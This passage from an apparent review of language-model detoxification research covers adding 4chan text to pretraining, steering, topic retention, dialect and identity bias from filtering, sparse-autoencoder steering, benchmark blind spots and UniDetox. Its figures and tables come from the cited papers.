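Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea by adding abusive text to a clean corpus on purpose. Their reasoning begins with superposition, the theory that a language model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. The features can't all have directions at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. For features with directions $v_1,\dots,v_N$ of length 1, they define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

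$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Steering shifts a hidden state along the toxicity direction, which also moves it along any direction that overlaps with that one. For example, if the overlap with the direction for informal speech is 0.8, a shift of 5 units along the toxicity direction also moves the state 4 units towards informal speech, compared with 2 units if the overlap is 0.4.

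Li and colleagues suspected that a model represents rare features poorly, using directions that largely overlap with those of more common features. They trained a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional hidden state on artificial sequences containing 12 features. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The common features had an average entanglement, a measure of this overlap, of about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that of the common features as they became more frequent.

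This supports the claim about rare features, but the team did not steer the tiny model, so the experiment does not show how much the overlap matters in practice.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained each version twice, using the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough text from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. Holding the amount of clean text constant avoids the main weakness of earlier filtering experiments, in which removing toxic text also reduced the total amount of training text.

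General ability barely changed as the share of 4chan text grew, and toxicity detection improved. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.1% with 10%.

The team then trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. With 25% 4chan text, average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher than in the clean model, and more heads reached high accuracy. The average gain is small, and the range reflects variation between heads in one pair of models, so it may understate how much the result would vary across training runs. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words, compared with about 6 in the clean model. The probes measure how well a model separates toxic text from harmless text, but the team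 did not measure how much toxicity overlaps with other features in Olmo.

In the paper's most important experiment, Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads at three strengths. The models then continued 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on held-out web text, and the last column converts it to perplexity.

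| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 | 14.2 |
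| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 | 25.3 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it is less toxic on both tests at every strength, but its loss is also higher each time, so comparing the models at the same loss is fairer. Strong steering nearly doubles the 4chan model's perplexity, so the very low toxicity scores in the bottom row come with much worse language modeling.

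The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses, at 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. It is slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 against 13.33, but the small difference in loss roughly accounts for that gap, so the models are effectively tied on that benchmark.

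With weak steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.65 and scores 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. Interpolating between the clean model's results gives about 24 at the same loss. The gap on ToxiGen is much larger, 16.25 against about 35. Adding 4chan text therefore seems to reduce toxicity on both tests when steering is weak, but the advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappears with stronger steering.

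The results on the two tests may differ because the tests cover different kinds of abuse. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, which are common on the Politically Incorrect board, where the 4chan posts came from. RealToxicityPrompts covers a wider range of rudeness. The probes were also trained on ToxiGen, so if the team used them to choose the heads and directions for steering, that would favour the ToxiGen results.

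Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't fit the overlap theory neatly, because the same amount of steering should do less damage if toxicity overlaps less with other features in the 4chan model. One possible reason is that this kind of steering usually scales each shift by how much a head's activations vary along the chosen direction. They may vary more in a model trained on a lot of abusive text, so "strong" steering would shift them further.

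### Does the benefit extend beyond steering?

Li and colleagues also put a request for respectful, unbiased text before the prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, this request barely changed the clean model's score, from 31.15 to 31.00, but lowered the 4chan model's from 46.08 to 24.84. A base model may need to have seen a lot of toxic text before a request to avoid it has much effect.

Including toxic text in pretraining lowered RealToxicityPrompts scores most clearly after preference training with DPO. The clean model then scored 29.67 and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.02, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). Even 5% lowered the score to 19.85. After supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, the drop was much smaller, from 28.00 to 25.78. Both methods are forms of instruction tuning, so these results matter less to someone who wants to keep a base model.

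MEDA and INST did worse on both tests than the 4chan model with weak steering, and they had a higher loss. INST scored 18.99 on ToxiGen but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely better than the clean model with no label. These results are hard to reconcile with the large reductions Prabhumoye and colleagues reported. If the labelled models were trained on C4 alone, their training data would have included very little text with a toxic label, which could explain the weak results.

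A test with adversarial prompts was less conclusive. The team used an algorithm to search for text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

### How much toxic text to keep

Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the pretraining data was 4chan text, and it rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues chose 10% using the same ToxiGen results they reported, and they advise developers to find the right share for their own models. Their models had a billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Current models are far larger and may have enough capacity to represent toxicity well from much less exposure.

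C4 is also unusually clean. A typical web corpus already contains some abusive text (about 4% of samples in Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus), so a developer who wants the model to recognise toxicity may only need to filter less, rather than add text from 4chan.

The unsteered rows of the table matter most for developers who release raw weights, because those developers can't make users steer the model. Without steering, adding 10% 4chan text raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by almost half, from 31.15 to 46.08. Keeping more toxic text makes sense mainly for developers who run the model themselves and can apply the steering every time.

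## Does a detoxified model stay on topic, and whose speech does it lose?

Human raters found that some detoxified models stay on topic about as well as the originals, while others do much worse. In two studies from 2021, detoxification also worsened models' predictions most on text about minority groups and text in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

### Three kinds of failure

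Suppose a model is given the invented prompt "The new coach is useless, and the fans". A harmless, on-topic continuation would be "want a replacement before the cup game". A detoxified model might instead write something ungrammatical, such as "has wanting of the season who", or something fluent but off-topic, such as "have three speeds and a quiet setting for bedrooms".

The third failure is visible only across many texts. A model might mention Muslims in one of every 200 texts before detoxification and one of every 5,000 afterwards. Each text could still be fluent and fit its prompt, but the model would have almost stopped writing about Muslims.

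### How researchers measure topic retention

When a second model computes the perplexity of a continuation, the figure rises if the sentence breaks down, but it can also rise if the subject changes abruptly. Topic retention therefore needs its own measure. The cheapest is embedding similarity. A separate model turns the prompt $x$ and the continuation $y$ into vectors $e(x)$ and $e(y)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

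$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(y)\|}$$

Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. But a model could get a perfect score by repeating the prompt.

A language model can also judge the output, but the result depends on what it is asked to rate. In the CausalDetox experiments, Wang and colleagues told the judge to rate linguistic quality "regardless of its content", so the sentence about quiet fans would get full marks. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a paper on steering with sparse autoencoders, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the fluency of 250 continuations. Under constant steering at a strength of 1.5 or more, almost none of GPT-2's output was fluent. Fluency scores are useful for finding broken sentences, but they are little help in checking whether the rest stayed on topic.

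The same gap appears in the separate task of rewriting rude sentences. *Text Detoxification* (2025) found that all the systems it compared wrote fluently, with little difference in their fluency scores, but several of the strongest detoxifiers changed the meaning of the original.

### Human ratings of DExperts

Liu and colleagues asked people to judge topicality when they tested DExperts, the decoding method that combines an expert with an anti-expert. They used 120 random non-toxic prompts to compare DExperts with four alternatives: unmodified GPT-2 Large, PPLM, GeDi and a version of GPT-2 trained further on clean web text. Each prompt had two pairs of continuations per alternative, for a total of 960 comparisons. Three people rated each pair, choosing which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or calling the two equal. "Topical" meant natural, relevant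 and following logically from the prompt.

Raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, even though DExperts had higher perplexity. They picked DExperts as the less toxic of the two 10% more often than they picked GPT-2, and they also picked it more often than each of the other methods. The prompts were all non-toxic, so we can learn little from the experiment about the hardest cases.

A second experiment by the same team came closer to those cases. It used DExperts to make text more positive or more negative, including after prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. When DExperts steered these prompts towards positive text, raters found its output more topical and more fluent than that of every alternative, including unmodified GPT-2. This is surprising, because a method that works against the prompt should not stay on topic better than the original model. The question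 about topic also asked about naturalness, so part of the explanation may be that raters found pleasant text more natural.

The same experiment showed clear topic loss. Liu and colleagues had trained the experts on film reviews, and when they used one expert alone, it tended to turn every text towards films.

Lu and colleagues used a similar question to evaluate Quark, but also asked whether the continuation kept a "consistent tone, word choice, and structure". A polite continuation of an abusive prompt should therefore score lower, even if it stays exactly on topic.

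### Staying on topic can mean staying toxic

When a prompt insults immigrants, the continuation closest to it in meaning is often another insult to immigrants. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that the more similar a continuation was to a toxic prompt, the more toxic it tended to be, in tests with GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and an instruction-tuned Mistral model. Masking the toxic words in the prompts made this link much weaker. A method that raises embedding similarity on toxic prompts may therefore just be leaving more of the abuse in place.

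Their method, also called CMD, cleans the prompt before continuing it. To build training examples, Tang and colleagues:

1. use a small classifier to find the toxic segments of a prompt;
2. have a second model replace them with harmless words, and discard the prompt if five attempts fail to make it both clean and close to the original meaning;
3. have the language model continue the cleaned prompt several times, and keep the continuation with the lowest Perspective score;
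4. write out all these steps as one text, and train the model on 15,000 such texts using LoRA.

The training also includes a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's output towards the cleanest candidate and away from toxic ones:

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(z,z_+)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,z_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is a vector for the model's own output, $z_+$ is the vector for the cleanest candidate, the $z_i$ are the vectors for all the candidates, and $\tau$ is a temperature.

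In one of the training texts, the prompt uses a swear word in asking a group of people what they are going to do about something. The cleaned version leaves out the swear word, and the continuation begins "people who are on welfare?" After training, the model cleans each toxic prompt itself and then continues from the cleaned version. Base models can't do this without training. Given only a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the toxic segments and Llama-2-7B found 12.5%.

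The table compares CMD with earlier methods on GPT2-XL. For the last column, nine annotators compared CMD's continuations with those of each earlier method for consistency with the prompt.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | CMD more consistent / less / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 25.6% | 41.3 | not compared |
| DExperts | 56.1% | 12.6% | 65.9 | 37% / 34% / 29% |
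| GeDi | 3.5% | 5.3% | 200.1 | 69% / 14% / 17% |
| Toxification reversal | 62.5% | 12.2% | 46.3 | 36% / 17% / 47% |
| SGEAT | 68.0% | 17.2% | 33.0 | 25% / 14% / 61% |
| CMD | 17.0% | 4.2% | 30.4 | |

CMD does well, and it also worked on a newer base model, Llama-2-7B, cutting toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 79% to 6%. But its training prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, as did the test prompts, and Perspective both chose its training examples and scored its output. GeDi's toxicity probability of 3.5% must be a mistake. The same results give GeDi an expected maximum toxicity of 0.64 on toxic prompts, which is impossible if only 3.5% of those prompts ever led to a score above 0.5.

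The ratings only partly support the paper's argument that earlier methods drift off topic because they ignore the prompt. GeDi clearly drifts, but DExperts was almost level with CMD on consistency. Raters found CMD more coherent than DExperts in 43% of comparisons and less coherent in 11%, so DExperts seems to have had more trouble with coherence than with staying on topic.

GeDi also shows that a grammar score can be misleading. A classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences scored GeDi's output at 77.3%, slightly higher than unmodified GPT2-XL's 75.1%.

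CMD cleans the prompt first, so the model continues a sentence the user did not write. This hardly matters if cleaning removes one swear word, but someone simulating angry forum posts would lose the anger.

In a newer paper, Duan and colleagues score consistency by comparing the output with a Wikipedia text instead of the prompt. Unlike similarity to a toxic prompt, this score doesn't favor abusive output, but it would penalize a relevant reply in forum slang. *UniDetox* (2025) evaluates text quality by perplexity and by the variety of words and phrases, neither of which directly measures whether the text fits the prompt.

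### What filtering did to text about minority groups

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the third kind of failure by comparing training filters, output filtering and PPLM on one base model. Their results for training filters show the downside of stronger filtering. The last two columns give cross-entropy loss in nats per token.

| Toxicity cutoff | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss, all test documents | Loss, toxic test documents |
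|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.37 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.42 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.48 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.66 | 3.52 |

PPLM alone was less effective on toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 0.76. Combining the strictest training filter with output filtering lowered this to 0.08, and adding PPLM did not change it.

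Human raters found that the detoxified models kept to the style and topic of each prompt about as well as the original model did. The average score was 0.92 for the original and between 0.89 and 0.96 for the others. PPLM scored highest, but the team had first removed its most repetitive output. Three-quarters of the prompts in this test were non-toxic.

The damage appeared when the team measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four American ethnic groups, comparing each filtered model with the original. The original model predicted text about actresses and male actors almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412 nats), but training on filtered data raised the loss more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, at 3.46 nats compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but its loss rose the most. The filters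 therefore introduced a new bias here, since the original model did not favour European Americans.

Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model's loss was 5.53 nats on tweets in African American English, compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English associated with white speakers. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on African American English. That dialect makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, the training collection, so the model had little of it to learn from. C4's creators had already removed pages containing words on a list of insults and vulgar terms, including pages that used those words harmlessly, so even the "unfiltered" model may have been worse at African American English as a result.

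### When the remaining flags are mostly false alarms

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each continuation. Averaged over all the text, both the human ratings and the Perspective scores showed that detoxification reduced toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic.

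Suppose a classifier flags 100 continuations, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are false alarms. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic ones and none of the false alarms, 24 flags remain, and 20 of them are false alarms. Lowering the toxicity score further will then mostly remove harmless text.

Many of the false alarms mentioned minority groups. In the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% in the original model. For "muslim", the figures were 11.7% and 3.9%. The shares rose because other kinds of flagged text became rarer while sentences with these words still got high scores, so the increase doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote about these groups more often. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and the rest unclear. One flagged text described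 somebody as a proud and articulate member of the LGBT community.

The raters agreed only moderately with each other. Their instructions didn't make clear how to treat sarcasm, quoted abuse, or rudeness towards a hateful group such as Nazis.

### African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and keeping the least toxic of ten generated continuations. They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on White-aligned versions of the same tweets, and on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

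The matched tweets cover the same subject in different dialects, so this comparison is better controlled than most. Detoxification raised perplexity on every kind of text, but more on tweets in the dialect and tweets with identity mentions. PPLM, for instance, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions (increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token). Part of the general rise probably occurred because the methods had learned from online comments rather than tweets.

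Increasing GeDi's strength widened the gap. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting in the comparison. That ratio exaggerates the difference a reader would notice, because giving even a few tokens almost no chance of appearing can make perplexity enormous. At GeDi's usual strength, perplexity was nearly infinite on all the text, so Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main results.

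Human raters noticed the difference too. The team cut 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English in half, had the models continue them for 30 tokens, and asked three crowdworkers to compare each result with GPT-2's. More than 80% found GeDi less topical than GPT-2. All the methods did worse on topic, fluency and style after African American English prompts than after White-aligned ones, and the biggest drop was in topic. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as the more topical one only half as often after African American English prompts as after White-aligned ones.

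One pair of prompts described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, once in each dialect. The model trained on clean comments stayed on topic after the White-aligned version, but continued the other version with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". GeDi's continuation of that other version was barely intelligible. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the human ratings and the perplexities show the same pattern.

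### How classifiers learn to link identity with abuse

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, and the labels contain two misleading patterns. First, a lot of abuse targets minorities, so words for minorities often appear in toxic comments. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in five toxic comments and nine harmless ones, then 36% of the comments with that word are toxic, compared with 10% overall. A classifier that relied on the word alone would give a wedding announcement containing it a score of 0.36, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.2 would discard the announcement.

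Second, people who don't know a dialect misread it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. It also describes a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In another study, a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

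Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave 27.9% of the African American English tweets in their own dataset a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets. When they used the tweets as prompts, Perspective also rated the model's continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found no clear difference, but they read only 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

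Detoxification methods that use these labels pass the errors on to the model in different ways. A training filter removes text in the dialect from the training data. A guide model such as GeDi's associates the dialect's words with toxic text and lowers their probability. A steering direction calculated from labelled comments will contain any difference between the toxic and non-toxic ones, including dialect. Self-debiasing uses no labels, but it relies on what the model has learned about abusive text. Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based methods to have similar biases but did not test any.

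Strict filters add to the problem. Welbl and colleagues note that moderators are usually advised to act on Perspective scores of 0.7 to 0.9, and that its developers focus on reducing bias at high scores. Their training filters used cutoffs of 0.05 to 0.2, where small scoring errors determine which text the model is trained on.

### What has changed since 2021

Xu and colleagues proposed better labels as the main remedy, for example by changing what annotators see or splitting toxicity into finer categories. They also suggested training classifiers to ignore misleading patterns, but warned that the methods were still far from perfect. Perspective's scores have changed since these experiments, so the 2021 error rates may not describe the current version.

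The bias has not gone away, however. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. On average, it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". The result comes from one classifier and one researcher's benchmark, but many recent detoxification papers rely on Detoxify for their scores. Switching to a reward model, the kind of scorer used in preference training, may not help, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American speech in reward models too.

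Some newer methods could in principle do less damage. Gated steering doesn't alter text that its probe classifies as harmless, so it protects a dialect only if the probe can tell dialect from abuse. GLOSS selects its directions partly with a list of bad words, so it depends less on annotators' judgement of whole comments. But such a list can include words that a community uses about itself without hostility.

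The usual measurements would not show whether these methods do better, because a model could do well on toxicity, perplexity, variety and a knowledge test, the main measures in *UniDetox*, and still lose a dialect. Repeating Xu and colleagues' comparison on matched tweets would test for this and take little computing time. Researchers would also need to count how often each group appears in a large sample of the model's own text, before and after detoxification, because average loss can stay low even when a model almost never writes about a group.

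## What does detoxification cost in general capability?

Well-tuned detoxification methods often lower a base model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests by less than one percentage point. But these tests can miss severe damage. In one steering experiment, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote became incoherent while its test scores barely changed.

"Capability" can mean several things. Researchers measure knowledge by accuracy on exam-style questions, language modelling by loss on human-written text, and usable writing by having people or another model judge the text the model generates. Few papers measure all three. Duan and colleagues, for example, measure "general capability" by perplexity, repetition and overlap with Wikipedia's vocabulary, none of which tests knowledge directly.

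### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping features in a model's hidden states. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns $h$ into a list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to reconstruct $h$. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 entries, and its autoencoder in the experiment below has about 25,000 features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as swearing.

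In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders to detoxify two base models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a string of swear words and slurs through each model and noted which features were active on the most tokens. After discarding irrelevant ones by hand, they had between three and eight features per layer. They then subtracted a feature's direction from the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$:

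$$h_t\leftarrow h_t-\alpha_i\,M_t\,d_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the chosen strength multiplied by the highest activation that feature $i$ reached on the autoencoder's training text. The switch $M_t$ is either 0 or 1, and the team compared three rules for setting it:

- Constant steering sets it to 1 for every token, whatever the text is about.
- Per-input steering sets it to 1 for the whole text if the feature is active on any token.
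- Per-token steering sets it to 1 only for the tokens on which the feature is active.

These shifts are large. Suppose a swearing feature has a maximum activation of 40. At strength 1, steering reduces a token with that activation to zero, which removes only the swearing. But fewer than 0.5% of the activations the team examined were above zero, and constant steering subtracts the same amount from every token, 40 at strength 1 and 100 at strength 2.5. That moves the hidden states to values that ordinary text would never produce.

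### GPT-2 kept its scores but lost its fluency

Goyal and colleagues generated 20-token continuations of the challenging prompts at temperature 0, scored their toxicity with Detoxify, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of a sample. They measured knowledge with seven benchmarks at the highest strength, 2.5.

| Constant steering | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity at strength 2.5 | Near 0 at the better layer | 0.11 |
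| Fluency | Nearly all incoherent from strength 1.5 | About the same as before |
| Largest fall in benchmark accuracy | About 6 points (BoolQ) | About 2 points (RTE) |

Steering GPT-2 reduced toxicity more than any other method in the comparison, including DPO and ProFS. This is not much of an improvement, because the steering also produced gibberish, which is rarely toxic. Per-input and per-token steering kept more of GPT-2's output at least partly fluent but removed less toxicity. Steering worked much better on Gemma, where toxicity fell a lot and the text stayed readable. Only per-input steering at strength 2.5 in a late layer produced noticeably more broken text.

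Setting the toxic features to zero, without pushing them further, had a milder effect, lowering toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models kept their knowledge, and that GPT-2 became incoherent mainly because it struggled to choose suitable replacement words. They may be right, but the benchmarks are weak evidence. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters and is probably close to guessing on several of the tests, so it had little accuracy to lose. They also averaged the scores over two steered layers, which could hide a larger fall at one of them. Gemma had more knowledge to lose, but its writing didn't break down, so its results can't show whether knowledge survives when a model becomes incoherent.

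The paper suggests two reasons why Gemma degraded less, but tests neither. Gemma is about 20 times larger, which may make it less sensitive to steering. Its autoencoder also ignores activations below a threshold (JumpReLU), whereas GPT-2's keeps any positive activation (ReLU). Constant steering never runs the encoder, so this difference could matter only by affecting which directions and maximum activations the autoencoder learned. A third possibility is that a strength of 2.5 was a larger change relative to GPT-2's hidden state than to Gemma's, because the team scaled strength to each feature's highest activation and not to the size of the hidden state.

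Using an autoencoder with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 split Gemma's toxic features into narrower ones. Steering with the best of these left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the smaller autoencoder. Steering with the sum of the narrower features removed most of this difference.

A later method, *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), spreads the steering over several layers. It chooses features that tend to be active together in neighbouring layers and whose directions roughly agree, so that the shifts don't work against each other. On RealToxicityPrompts, it lowered Gemma 2 2B's toxicity by 0.113 and raised perplexity to 1.32 times its original level. Inference-time intervention lowered toxicity slightly more, by 0.119, and raised perplexity less, to 1.12 times. On prompts from a collection of online comments, CircuitSteer reduced toxicity more,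 by 0.072 against 0.027. Each test used only 100 prompts, half of them harmless, so neither ranking is secure.

### Why multiple-choice tests miss broken writing

A multiple-choice test of a base model usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without having it write anything. A question counts as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. The probabilities of other words in the vocabulary don't affect the score.

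Take the invented question "What do bees make?", with "honey", "milk" and "silk" as the options:

| Next word | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| honey | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| milk | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| silk | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The model answers correctly both times because "honey" still ranks above the other two options. But when generating text freely, the steered model would produce "the" nine times out of ten.

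The way some tests are scored cancels out part of the damage. To correct for answers that are common whatever the question, a program can divide each answer's probability given the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:".

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{P(c\mid\text{question})}{P(c\mid\text{“Answer:”})}$$

Suppose a detoxification method multiplies each word's probability by a factor that is the same in every context, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor for "honey" appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out, and the rescaling affects all the options equally. The ranking of one-word answers therefore cannot change, even if the factor for "the" is a million.

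Loss on real text would reveal the problem in the table, since the loss on "honey" rises from 0.5 to 3.5 nats. But it can miss other damage. When researchers measure loss, the model predicts each word from the human author's preceding words, so its mistakes can't accumulate. When the model generates text, each bad word becomes part of the context for the next one.

Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero, provides direct evidence that multiple-choice and open-question tests can give different results. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it the same questions in both formats. Among questions the original model had answered correctly in both, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer wrote it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

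Pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most likely answer, but the chance that at least one of ten random samples was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. When pruning made the model's top answer wrong, the right one had usually only moved down the ranking, and its first token typically ranked third or fourth.

Strict marking may explain some of this gap. When asked for the date the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as a failure, although it is only less precise. Pruned models also tend to write readable wrong answers, whereas steered GPT-2 wrote gibberish. Still, the same paired test would be a good way to check Goyal and colleagues' explanation. If steering only disrupts the choice of words, a steered model should often retain answers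 that it can't write.

### UniDetox

Fine-tuning can do the reverse and cost knowledge while the text still looks fluent. *UniDetox* presents a method for detoxifying many different models with one small set of texts:

1. Train GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 hateful statements to make a toxic copy.
2. Generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens, favouring tokens that the original model finds more likely than the toxic copy does.
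3. Train any other model on those texts.

In the second step, the probability of choosing token $v$ after the text so far, $s$, is

$$q(v\mid s)\propto\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)}{p_{\text{toxic}}(v\mid s)}$$

A token with a probability of 0.40 under both models gets a weight of 1, while one with a probability of 0.05 under the original model and 0.01 under the toxic copy gets a weight of 5. Without a cutoff, this weighting would favour very unlikely tokens and produce nonsense, so the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the original model's most likely token.

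The paper justifies the method with an approximation. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ are the two models' weights, then for a whole text $x$

$$\ln p_{\text{base}}(x)-\ln p_{\text{toxic}}(x)\approx(\theta_{\text{base}}-\theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ would move the weights. Training on a text with a high score therefore moves the original model further from its toxic copy. The approximation holds only for small changes to GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't explain why the texts also work on models with entirely different weights.

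They do work on three larger base models. Each cell in the table gives the toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts (scored with Perspective), the perplexity of the output, the number of distinct word pairs relative to length, and MMLU accuracy.

| Method | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 / 17.3 / 0.41 / 34.4% | 0.44 / 10.7 / 0.43 / 39.3% | 0.42 / 8.6 / 0.42 / 41.7% |
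| Training on ordinary GPT-2 XL text | 0.48 / 21.4 / 0.38 / 34.2% | 0.33 / 17.2 / 0.35 / 34.5% | 0.42 / 8.4 / 0.39 / 37.8% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.44 / 28.2 / 0.37 / 35.4% | 0.11 / 28.7 / 0.38 / 37.9% | 0.26 / 9.9 / 0.39 / 39.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 0.44 / 25.9 / 0.44 / 30.7% | 0.37 / 32.7 / 0.43 / 29.9% | 0.42 / 9.4 / 0.42 / 41.0% |
| UniDetox, low learning rate | 0.37 / 16.6 / 0.38 / 34.1% | 0.20 / 31.6 / 0.33 / 33.6% | 0.35 / 9.0 / 0.39 / 37.3% |
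| UniDetox, high learning rate | 0.13 / 10.6 / 0.27 / 30.2% | 0.17 / 7.9 / 0.23 / 34.0% | 0.14 / 7.7 / 0.24 / 36.3% |

Task arithmetic measures how training on toxic text changes a model's weights, then subtracts a multiple of that change from the model. UniDetox at the high learning rate reduces toxicity the most on OPT and LLaMA2. On Falcon, DExperts has lower toxicity by both Perspective and Detoxify scores, although the UniDetox paper says its own method does best there too.

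At the high learning rate, MMLU accuracy falls by 4 to 5.5 points. This loss is larger than it looks because guessing alone would score 25%. LLaMA2's lead over guessing shrinks from 16.7 points to 11.3, or by about a third. Falcon's lead shrinks by 37% and OPT's by 45%.

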